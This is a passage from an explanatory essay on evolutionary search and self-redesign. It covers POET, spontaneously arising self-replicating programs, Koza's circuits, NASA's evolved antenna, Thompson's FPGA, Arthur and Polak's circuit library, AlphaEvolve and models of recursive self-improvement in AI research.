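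5. At intervals, POET tries networks on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy replaces the resident.

POET's transfers let a walker get better at one course by training on another. In one run, a walker on flat ground moved forward with one knee near the floor. POET copied it to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand upright to get over them. POET later moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it did better than the original. The original had kept crouching despite further training on flat ground alone.

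The team then trained new networks directly on some of the hardest courses POET had solved. These networks typically stopped in front of a difficult obstacle and stayed there to avoid falling. Starting with an easy course and making it steadily more like the target helped with some of the easier targets, but not with the hardest. Useful intermediate courses evidently weren't always the obvious easier versions of the target.

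POET changes its problems and reuses its solutions, but its five obstacle settings, the walker's body, the laws of physics, the training method and the measure of how much courses differ stay fixed. Its new problems, such as wider gaps, are therefore harder versions of familiar ones. In 2020, Wang and colleagues replaced the settings with evolving networks that generate the terrain, and compared courses by how the walkers ranked on them. They also counted how many new courses the system both created and solved. By this count, the original POET slowed down, while the new version was still adding to its total when the experiment ended, though all of its courses were landscapes to walk across.

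### Self-replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida started with self-replicating programs written by people. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled 131,072 tapes with 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions in the language they used. Their system picks two tapes, joins them, runs the result as one program for a limited time and separates them again. A tape can change itself or its partner while it runs. The system doesn't reward copying, but a tape that overwrites its partner with itself becomes more common.

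Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They took over about as often without background mutation. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators arose from programs rewriting one another, rather than from random mutation or lucky starting tapes.

Some of the same researchers have since qualified this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that can recognise a self-replicator before it takes over. They compared interaction with simply generating random programs:

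| How programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as common as in interacting programs | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the byte 64 added to the instruction half | 94,000 |

Byte 64 helps because it can set the positions for reading and writing exactly one tape apart. A person who understands the language can therefore make random search far faster than interaction, but without that help, interaction was faster. When the team left programs in place and changed about 1% of their bytes at a time, with all bytes equally likely, the first replicator took 440 million tests. With the best mixture of bytes, it took about 1 million.

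When the team blocked programs from building up ever longer combinations of copied pieces, replicators still arose, although they didn't take over. Recombination was therefore not necessary for replicators to arise. Knierim and colleagues still think recombination is powerful in living things, but say researchers have yet to find a good equivalent in software.

Whether replicators arise also depends on the rules of the world. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw them arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where their shortest handwritten replicator took 60 bytes. A replicator that they planted there could still spread. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) built a world that can carry out any computation but in which no replicator can exist. Its computing elements leave marks as they move along a strip, and an element stops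 immediately if it meets another element or another element's marks. Information therefore can't pass between elements, and Cotler and colleagues prove that no active pattern can multiply without limit.

### When copying and problem-solving evolve together

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) combined spontaneous replication with tasks. The researchers started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate, such as a quadratic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs need loops for the harder formulas. A program that calculates correctly for three test inputs interacts with other programs more often, but it spreads only if it can also copy itself.

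The first successful replicators consisted of many pairs of instructions, each of which copied two bytes. They filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators used LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks began to rise.

When the researchers removed LDIR and similar instructions, programs evolved a loop around another instruction that copies one byte at a time. The new method took over completely only when there were tasks to solve. Compact copying also survived mutations better, but tasks gave it a further advantage by making the space it left free useful. Selection for calculation therefore changed how programs reproduced, which is clear evidence of self-redesign.

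When 5% of interactions were drawn from the whole population, solutions to easier formulas could spread to groups working on harder ones, which used them as stepping stones. Without any such contact, groups solved nothing beyond first-degree formulas. With 50%, they did worse than with 5%. When all 524,288 programs had the same task, they also failed on the harder formulas, even with rewards for partial progress.

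However, self-redesign didn't make the search better at solving tasks. When the researchers made copying automatic and error-free in a control experiment, the programs solved more of the harder tasks, because they no longer had to spend memory on copying or risk damaging the code for it. Evolving their own copying did let programs reach solutions by more varied routes. Both versions are firmly limited by the 32 bytes allowed per program and by the set of formulas, which people chose.

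Mutation can also come from inside the evolving system. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained neural networks both to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of 100 bits. Each network then copied its own 100-bit genome, and its mistakes became its offspring's mutations. The genome also set how training was divided between copying and recognition, so the mutation rate could evolve, and it did over 6,000 generations of 1,000 networks each. But the genome's length, the digit task, the training method and the translator from bits to network designs stayed fixed.

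### Language and vision models as judges and designers

In novelty search, people must write a formula for difference, and no simple formula captures every interesting kind of change. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues' *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2025) uses CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned images. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images usually get similar lists. The program runs many worlds, takes pictures of each at intervals, and favours worlds whose pictures keep differing from their own earlier ones. Among 262,144 simple grid worlds, it ranked Conway's Game of Life, a famous example of complex behaviour from simple rules, in the top 5%.

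Using CLIP avoids the need to write a new formula for each world, but CLIP evaluates only images. It might therefore rate a change in colour as novel and miss an important change in a program's hidden workings. CLIP was trained on what people had chosen to photograph and describe, so its evaluations still depend on human judgement, though less directly than in Avida.

In OMNI-EPIC, language models write new tasks as code and judge whether each is interestingly different from those in an archive, while other programs learn to solve them. Code can describe many more tasks than POET's obstacle settings. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* that the agents in such systems do not rewrite the mechanism that improves them.

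*Digital Red Queen*, by Kumar and colleagues (2026), applies a language model to Core War, a game from the 1980s in which two programs share a memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the model writes and edits programs, and the system keeps those that do best against the winners of all earlier rounds, so the test gets harder as the programs improve. Over successive rounds, the winners also got better against human-written programs that the system had not used for selection.

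Competition produced better all-round fighters, but the winners from separate runs came to behave more alike, even though their code stayed different. The language model that wrote the programs stayed the same throughout, so new programs could make the contest harder but couldn't make the model better at writing them.

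## Circuits and antennas designed by blind variation and selection

The programs that evolved in Tierra and Avida were of little use outside those simulated worlds, but engineers have also applied variation and selection to practical problems, producing filters, lenses and an antenna that flew in space. Each run fits the strong reading of "without general intelligence", because nobody guides the search and the computer has no understanding of circuits or antennas. The project as a whole fits only the weak reading, because people choose the problem, write the test and decide which parts a design may contain.

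### How the search works

The basic method is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland set out in a 1975 book. It describes each design by a string of symbols, much as DNA describes an organism:

1. The computer fills a population with random strings.
2. It tests the design that each string describes and gives it a score, which researchers call its fitness.
3. It picks parents, favouring strings with high scores.
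4. It cuts two parents at the same point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. This kind of recombination is called crossover.
5. It changes a few symbols at random.
6. It replaces the old strings with the new ones and returns to step 2.

Suppose a device has six switches and works best at the setting 110101. The program doesn't know this, and its test reports only how many switches are right. The first generation might be:

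| String | Switches right |
|---|---|
| 100100 | 4 |
| 011101 | 4 |
| 010010 | 2 |
| 001110 | 1 |

The program picks the top two as parents and cuts both in the middle. Joining 100 to 101 gives 100101, which has five switches right. Joining 011 to 100 gives 011100, which has three. A mutation that then flips one switch in the better child has a one-in-six chance of correcting the second switch and completing the solution, while any other flip makes the child worse.

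Six switches have only 64 settings, so the program could simply try them all. With 1,800 switches there are about 10^542.

Genetic programming breeds computer programs instead of strings of fixed length. To design a circuit, it works like this:

1. The computer writes random programs whose instructions insert components, such as capacitors, or connect parts in series or in parallel.
2. Each program starts from a very simple circuit, often a single wire, and builds it up into a complete one.
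3. A simulator calculates how the circuit behaves, and the computer scores it against the specification.
4. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents. Two parents swap branches, which are groups of instructions that build one part of the circuit. The computer also mutates, duplicates or deletes a branch now and then.
5. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

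Since the branches can differ in length, the number of components and their layout evolve along with their values.

### Koza's circuits and lenses

John Koza of Stanford University is the best-known advocate of genetic programming. His *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) lists 76 results by various research groups that he considers competitive with human work. A result qualifies if it meets any of eight criteria, such as matching a previously patented invention or winning a contest against people.

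One of his group's early successes was a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first random generation had a single working part, a capacitor that led some of the signal to ground. The final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, each made of a capacitor to ground and an inductor in line with the signal. George Campbell had patented this design in 1917.

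Koza found that runs typically start from something this simple. In a circuit with many active parts, every part needs the right connections and a value that suits all the others, and random assembly almost never achieves that. A lone capacitor filters the signal badly, but well enough for later generations to improve on it.

The group also evolved designs that met the specifications of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and six lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000. Only one design in each set of six would have infringed the original patent, and the rest did the job differently. Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built Invention Machine* (2006) reports that one evolved eyepiece had a field of view 10 degrees wider than the 55 degrees of the patented one. Blind search can evidently find designs that people had missed, but the patents had already shown which problems were worth solving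 and that they could be solved.

Koza's group recorded how many human-competitive results it obtained on each of its computers:

| Computer | Period | Speed (first = 1) | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech machine | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec machine | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha machine | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
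| 1,000-node Pentium II machine | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The results also became harder to obtain. The first machine solved toy problems, later ones matched twentieth-century patents, and the last matched patents only a year or two old. A run of nearly 29 days on that last machine produced two new designs for industrial controllers, and the group received a patent for them in 2005.

Koza concluded that genetic programming can turn growth in computing power into better designs, and he predicted a growing flow of results. The table supports the first claim, but it also shows how much computing the designs took. The Pentium machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec and produced the same number of results in about half the time. If both ran constantly, each result on the newer machine took roughly 30 times as much computing. The exponential growth came from the chips, and nothing in this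 comparison suggests that the search itself was becoming more productive, though the comparison is rough because the newer machine's problems were harder.

### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three small satellites. The contractor had hand-designed a radio antenna for them called a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires spiral around a common axis. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues evolved alternative antennas and compared them with the contractor's design.

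Evolved wire antennas of this kind are built up using an instruction that adds a straight piece of wire of a given length at a given angle. Jason Lohn told SpaceNews that the team specified the performance it wanted and the program kept the designs that came closest. The first design took about 10 hours of computing.

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, describes how a team used two evolutionary algorithms that represented antennas differently and had different fitness scores, then built the best design from each. While those antennas were being tested for flight, NASA changed the requirements of the ST5 mission. The team adjusted the algorithms, mainly the fitness scores, and within a month had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. One of the new antennas went into space on 22 March 2006, and the document describes the ST5 antennas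 as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

In 2004, the project won one of two gold prizes at the first Humies, annual awards for evolutionary computation that competes with human work.

When the requirements changed, it was almost enough to change the evaluator and run the search again, whereas an engineer might have had to rethink the design from the beginning. But people still had to notice the change and translate the new requirements into a score.

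### Thompson's chip

A design that evolves in a simulator can use only the effects the simulator includes. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment from the mid-1990s in which Adrian Thompson tested every candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuit changes when a computer loads new settings into it. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

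The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would make this easy, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the waves last about 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task impossible.

The genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 circuits. It copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. To test a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

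The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and by generation 650, its output had begun to differ between the two tones. At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, but rare errors continued until around generation 4,100.

Thompson then froze cells one at a time and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers avoid such effects because they use the cells as logic gates that are either on or off, which keeps a design simple enough to understand. The genetic algorithm did not depend on anyone understanding the design, so any effect that raised the score could survive.

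The same freedom made the circuit fragile. It worked across the roughly 10°C range of temperatures present during its evolution, but made errors when Thompson cooled the chip to 23.5°C or warmed it to 43°C. When he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. But another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

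Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only robust circuits would survive. Some 25 years later, hardware that evolves in this way still had no known mainstream application, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*.

### Arthur and Polak's library of circuits

Koza's and Thompson's runs each addressed one problem, starting from random designs and reusing nothing from earlier runs. W. Brian Arthur, who theorized that new technologies are combinations of older ones, wanted to see what happens when finished parts stay available for later designs.

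*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak 2004; journal version 2006) starts with one kind of part, the NAND gate, and a fixed list of 87 needs. These needs are logic functions that range from negation to adding two 8-bit numbers.

At each step, the program draws up to 12 parts, wires them together at random and tests the result. It stores any circuit that meets a need, comes closer to meeting one than any circuit found so far, or uses fewer parts to do the same job as an existing one. The program can then use the stored circuit as a single part, however many gates it contains.

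Partly correct circuits can be useful. One stored circuit added two 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit wrong. A later step attached a few parts that corrected this digit, producing a working 2-bit adder.

Arthur and Polak usually stopped a run after 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours. Across these runs, the program produced circuits such as eight-input AND, OR and exclusive-OR, a test of whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and a 4-bit adder, although no single run produced all of them. When they restricted the list to needs that seemed useful for building adders, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps.

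An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, which can be set in 2^16 = 65,536 ways. For each setting, the nine outputs can show any of 2^9 = 512 patterns. There are therefore 512^65,536 possible functions, or more than 10^177,554, and only one of them is addition. Random wiring alone would have had a negligible chance of finding it.

The program could build larger circuits by reusing ones it had stored. A full adder, which adds three single binary digits, takes nine NAND gates in the usual textbook design, and a 4-bit adder takes more than 30. Each step can combine at most 12 parts, so no single step could build a 4-bit adder from NAND gates alone. But four full adders in a chain make a 4-bit adder, so a single step can produce one once the program has stored a full adder. Arthur, in *An Experiment in Evolution*, describes long quiet periods followed by bursts of new circuits. For example, a full adder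 might appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders fairly soon afterwards.

The program also depended on needs of intermediate difficulty. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shorter list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Experiments with Avida had already found the same dependence on rewards for simpler tasks.

They then replaced the sensible intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, and the program did worse. When they made a random function the final goal, the program often couldn't reach it from the original needs. A library evidently helps most when complicated designs repeat simpler ones in a regular pattern, as adders do. Much of human technology is built this way, but the simulation doesn't show what share.

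Better circuits also made older ones obsolete. If circuit 124 is used only as a part of circuit 136, and the program finds a better replacement for 136 that doesn't contain 124, then 124 drops out of use, and some of its own parts may too. In one run, the program happened to produce a circuit for logical implication before one for negation and used the implication circuit in dozens of others, until simpler parts gradually replaced it.

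Most of these waves of obsolescence were small and a few were large, and their sizes roughly followed a power law, as those of earthquakes do. Arthur and Polak take this as a sign that the system was in a critical state, in which one replacement can set off a collapse of almost any size. They call the evidence suggestive. It can't be conclusive, because the library never grew big enough for a very large collapse.

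### Does a growing library count as self-redesign?

The program arguably redesigns itself, because its discoveries change what its next step can produce. It cannot wire up a 4-bit adder in one step until it has a full adder, after which it needs four copies of that part and the right connections. Its successes also change what it is likely to try. Half of its draws come from a pool that holds the NAND gate and every circuit that exactly meets a need, so a newly successful part quickly turns up in many experiments.

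The rules, however, stay the same. The program wires parts together as randomly at step 250,000 as at step 1. After it builds a 2-bit and a 3-bit adder out of full adders, it still has no rule that favors chaining full adders. It can't raise the limit of 12 parts, change the odds of drawing from each pool or add a new need.

A growing library also makes the search harder by adding combinations to try. If a circuit requires four particular parts in a particular order, a random draw from 10 parts gets them once in 10,000 attempts on average, and a draw from 100 parts once in 100 million. Similarly, some of Arthur and Polak's runs with the full list of needs, which gives a broad library, took over 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder. With the short list, the program found the harder 8-bit adder in less than a tenth as many steps.

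The library is best seen as a limited form of self-redesign, because it changes which designs the search can reach but not the search method. Shortening the list of needs improved speed the most, and only Arthur and Polak could do that.

### Why the runs stop improving

Once a design passes a fixed test, selection stops improving its function. Thompson ran his experiment for about 1,000 generations after the last errors had disappeared and saw no further change in the best circuit's behaviour. After Arthur and Polak's program has met every need, it can still find circuits with fewer components, but no new functions.

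In an economy, new technologies create new needs, as cars created a demand for petrol stations and traffic lights. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) therefore models a society's needs, problems and goals as well as its technologies. Arthur and Polak would have preferred needs to arise within their artificial world, but they listed them in advance to keep the model simple.

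Writing a good test is also difficult. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, when it had to reward much smaller improvements. He also had to correct the final score for a slight bias in the measurements, since otherwise circuits that merely connected the input to the output scored well enough to trap the search. In a Bell Labs study, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), circuits that were supposed to oscillate at a target frequency satisfied the test by using a harmonic of it. These circuits were as sensitive as Thompson's to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon.

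The time and money needed for testing set another limit. Thompson's experiment took two to three weeks, almost all of it on five-second tests. If each test had taken an hour, the same 250,000 evaluations would have taken more than 28 years. Koza also reports that simulating the designs took most of the computer time behind the 76 results. According to Popular Science, each of his group's later inventions took between a day and a month, and the electricity cost more than $3,000 a month. Faster chips can shorten a simulation, but not an experiment that depends on crops growing or metal rusting.

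Designs of variable length can also grow without improving. A program that calculates x + (y − y) gives the same answer as one that calculates x, so both score the same on a test of the answer. Useless code may also spread, because offspring still work when a crossover falls inside it. Researchers call this growth bloat. It slows testing and makes changes less likely to affect what the program does.

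One of Arthur and Polak's 4-bit adders contained a 3-bit adder that contributed nothing. Such leftovers usually disappeared because the program replaced circuits with smaller equivalents. A general penalty on size works similarly, but too heavy a penalty also removes unfinished structures that later generations could have completed.

### Recent prize winners

Evolutionary methods still produce new results in many fields. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* lists AutoNumerics-Zero, which evolves programs that calculate mathematical functions, as the 2026 gold winner. The silver went to an analysis of marine fossils, and one of the two bronzes went to compact quantum circuits for Grover's search algorithm. In 2024, a bronze winner used a genetic algorithm to place macros on chips, the task for which Google built AlphaChip.

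The standard has risen too. In 2026 the organisers cut the eight criteria to four and no longer accept a result just because it matches an old patent. Koza's version of Campbell's filter would not qualify today. The list can't show whether useful results are arriving faster, as Koza predicted they would, because it depends on who chooses to enter. The competition had 15 entries in 2025 and nine in 2026.

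Some recent entrants use language models instead of blind variation. A method that uses one to write new search algorithms won silver in 2025, and ShinkaEvolve, which uses them to edit programs, was a finalist in 2026.

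## AlphaEvolve, a language model used as the source of variation

Genetic programming changes designs at random, so most of the designs it tests are poor. A language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, can read code and suggest a plausible change. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to generate the variations in an evolutionary search. It has improved mathematical results, Google's computing systems and the training of the language models it uses.

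Its predecessor, FunSearch, appeared in 2023. FunSearch asked a language model to rewrite one short function, tested the result, and put good versions into later requests so that the model could build on them. AlphaEvolve does the same with much larger programs:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
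| Time to test one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Goals | one score | several scores |
| Benefit from larger language models | none | better results |

Because AlphaEvolve does better with better language models, its results can improve without any change to the evolutionary part.

### How a run works

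Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that starts with a person and then runs by itself:

1. The user writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user also supplies a complete first program, which can be very crude, and adds comments that mark the blocks of code AlphaEvolve may change.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few other past programs as inspiration.
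3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. Users can add equations or research papers.
4. A language model replies with an edit, which names a passage of code to find and gives the text to put in its place.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program. Candidates face small, easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to expensive tests.
6. AlphaEvolve stores the new program and its scores in the archive, then returns to step 2.

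In an example from the paper, the parent program trains a neural network to recognise images and scores 86.2%. The language model writes that the network is too small. It increases the number of building blocks from three to six, keeps their sizes compatible, and switches to a training method that discourages overfitting. Random mutation would be very unlikely to make all these changes at once, and a version with only some of them might not run.

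AlphaEvolve's archive has to supply parents that are both good and varied, so it combines two older ideas. It keeps the best program of each of many types instead of only the best overall, and it divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly apart. The 2025 version used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

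Users can evolve a solution directly or evolve a program that searches for one. For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues gave each candidate program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. The final answer often came from a series of programs. Early ones made large gains from a random start, and later ones fine-tuned an already good solution.

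AlphaEvolve changes how it searches for solutions to a particular problem. It can also have the language model rewrite the instructions in its own prompts, and it evolves these instructions in a separate archive. Both are limited forms of self-redesign, because the evaluator, the language models and the code that runs the cycle stay fixed during a run.

### Results in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It started from a standard optimisation program and reached the successful version through 15 mutations.

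Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because a program can treat each entry of a 4-by-4 matrix as a smaller matrix and apply the method again. A matrix with 4,096 rows allows six levels of this. Strassen's method then needs 49^6, or about 13.8 billion, multiplications, and AlphaEvolve's needs 48^6, or about 12.2 billion, which is 12% fewer. As the matrices grow, the number of multiplications rises as the size to the power 2.807 with Strassen's method and 2.792 with the new one, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The new method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers, and for such matrices with 4,096 rows, the extra arithmetic would outweigh the saving.

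AlphaEvolve found better methods for 14 matrix sizes in all. It only matched the best known methods for 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 matrices.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Most of the improvements they give as examples are small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, when the previous record was 592. On a problem about overlapping sets that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, it lowered the upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Google DeepMind published the solutions, so other mathematicians can check them.

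Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve on the theoretical question of how low the exponent for matrix multiplication can go. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve edits a program that runs for about five hours on one graphics processor and produces a bound on the exponent. The researchers then recalculated the bound with exact fractions because rounding errors could have made it look better than it was.

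### Google's account of other uses

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account from May of that year, lists uses in science, computing and business. Every figure below comes from Google or from a customer whose results Google published:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning flows in power grids | a neural network finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
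| Google's Spanner database | 20% less writing to storage per request |
| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | errors 10 times lower than with earlier designs |
| Klarna, a payments company | one large AI model trains twice as fast |
| FM Logistic | delivery routes 10.4% more efficient |
| Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | molecular models train and run about 4 times as fast |

The list covers an unusually wide range for one search program. It omits how often AlphaEvolve failed and the resources each success took, so it can't show how productive the search is or whether it is speeding up.

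Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve is now regularly used to design TPUs, the AI chips for which AlphaChip already places components. AlphaEvolve's first contribution was a change to the code for an arithmetic circuit, which removed some unnecessary bits. Engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the usual design software independently found the same unnecessary bits at a later stage, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip. In 2026, Google credited AlphaEvolve with a "counterintuitive" circuit in the next generation of TPUs but didn't say how much it saves.

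On 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind published work on quantum algorithms done by teams of agents based on its newer Gemini 4 model. These agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps. Infobae reports that several independent teams worked on each problem. The agents had to prove an idea correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, before it could enter a shared notebook. Every four hours, agents from each team met in a virtual conference to compare proposals.

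The computing resources needed for a circuit for studying nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8. This measure combines the number of operations with the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The resources needed fell by a factor of 8 for simulating a common light-sensitive molecule and by a factor of 2.5 for simulating an enzyme that breaks down most medicines. These figures are again Google's own, and no existing machine can run the circuits.

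The method differs from AlphaEvolve's in all three parts of the search. AlphaEvolve's controlling program chooses the parents and asks a model for one edit at a time, whereas the Gemini 4 agents developed ideas over many steps and exchanged them. AlphaEvolve runs each candidate to measure its performance, but nobody could run these circuits, so each one needed a proof that it worked. The shared notebook replaced the archive. People still played a large part, and the researchers credit their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and their design of the teams for the results.

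### The loop back into AI

Three of AlphaEvolve's results save computing power that Google can spend on AI, including on AlphaEvolve.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. A computer that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processor is idle, so a poor choice of jobs wastes capacity. Google tested the rule in a simulator and then introduced it in all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

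AlphaEvolve also made one of the kernels used to train Gemini an average of 23% faster. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

The two percentages differ so much because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that shortens training by 1%, the kernel must have taken roughly 5% of the training time. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

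AlphaEvolve sped up another widely used kernel by 32%. Language models use this kernel when they answer requests. Other companies are building similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's program made kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on real workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours.

A 1% saving can compound if later rounds bring more savings. If each round shortens training by 1% of its current length, training takes 0.99^n of the original time after n rounds. This falls to one half when n = ln 2 / −ln 0.99, or about 69. Novikov and colleagues say improving the next version of AlphaEvolve through this loop takes months. At three months per round, 69 rounds would take about 17 years.

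The result depends heavily on whether the savings shrink:

| Savings per round | Training speed after 10 rounds | Rounds to double the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 1.11 | 69 |
| 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on | 1.02 | never |
| 1%, with each saving a tenth larger than the last | 1.17 | 22 |

If the savings halve each round, the total never gets much beyond 1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2%, however many rounds there are. The process speeds up only in the last pattern, and nobody has yet shown that AlphaEvolve's savings follow it.

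Many small savings can add up in AI training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder. That is an average of 4.4% per improvement. Each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

A 1% saving is also small compared with other sources of progress. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so it rises by 1% every two or three days. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate". They suggest a more direct loop, in which Google would train the next language model on what AlphaEvolve has found. That model might then propose better edits as well as cost less to train.

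### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AlphaEvolve is one of many tools that AI companies use to speed up their own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the combined strength of this feedback and ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

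The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing. A 1% rise in A affects the pace of further progress directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. It also affects the pace indirectly, because more efficient training produces more capable AI, which helps with research. If the two effects together raise the pace by more than 1%, growth accelerates by itself. This is the condition p > 1 in the growth rule from the first section.

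Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition into a number that companies could measure:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it. A doubling of efficiency has therefore required about a doubling of effort.
2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score.
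3. With no additional people or chips, those 4.5 points would have to double the productivity of research. That works out at about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

They estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers that the real figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would make research about 1.5 times as productive, when it needs to be twice as productive. By their equations, this feedback would still make the growth that comes from hiring researchers and buying chips about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but growth would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

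The 9% is a rough estimate that has been rising, and it is based largely on people's own reports, which vary widely. In one survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a factor of about 4 for one of its models. The 15% is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than assumed, each unit of it achieves less and the threshold is higher.

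Even an acceleration that passed the threshold could be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and further improvement can never bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". Kernel improvements are a likely example, because a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

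*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that the agents contribute to AI research but make only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, a burst of improvements would be weak evidence of how fast progress will be once the easy ones run out.

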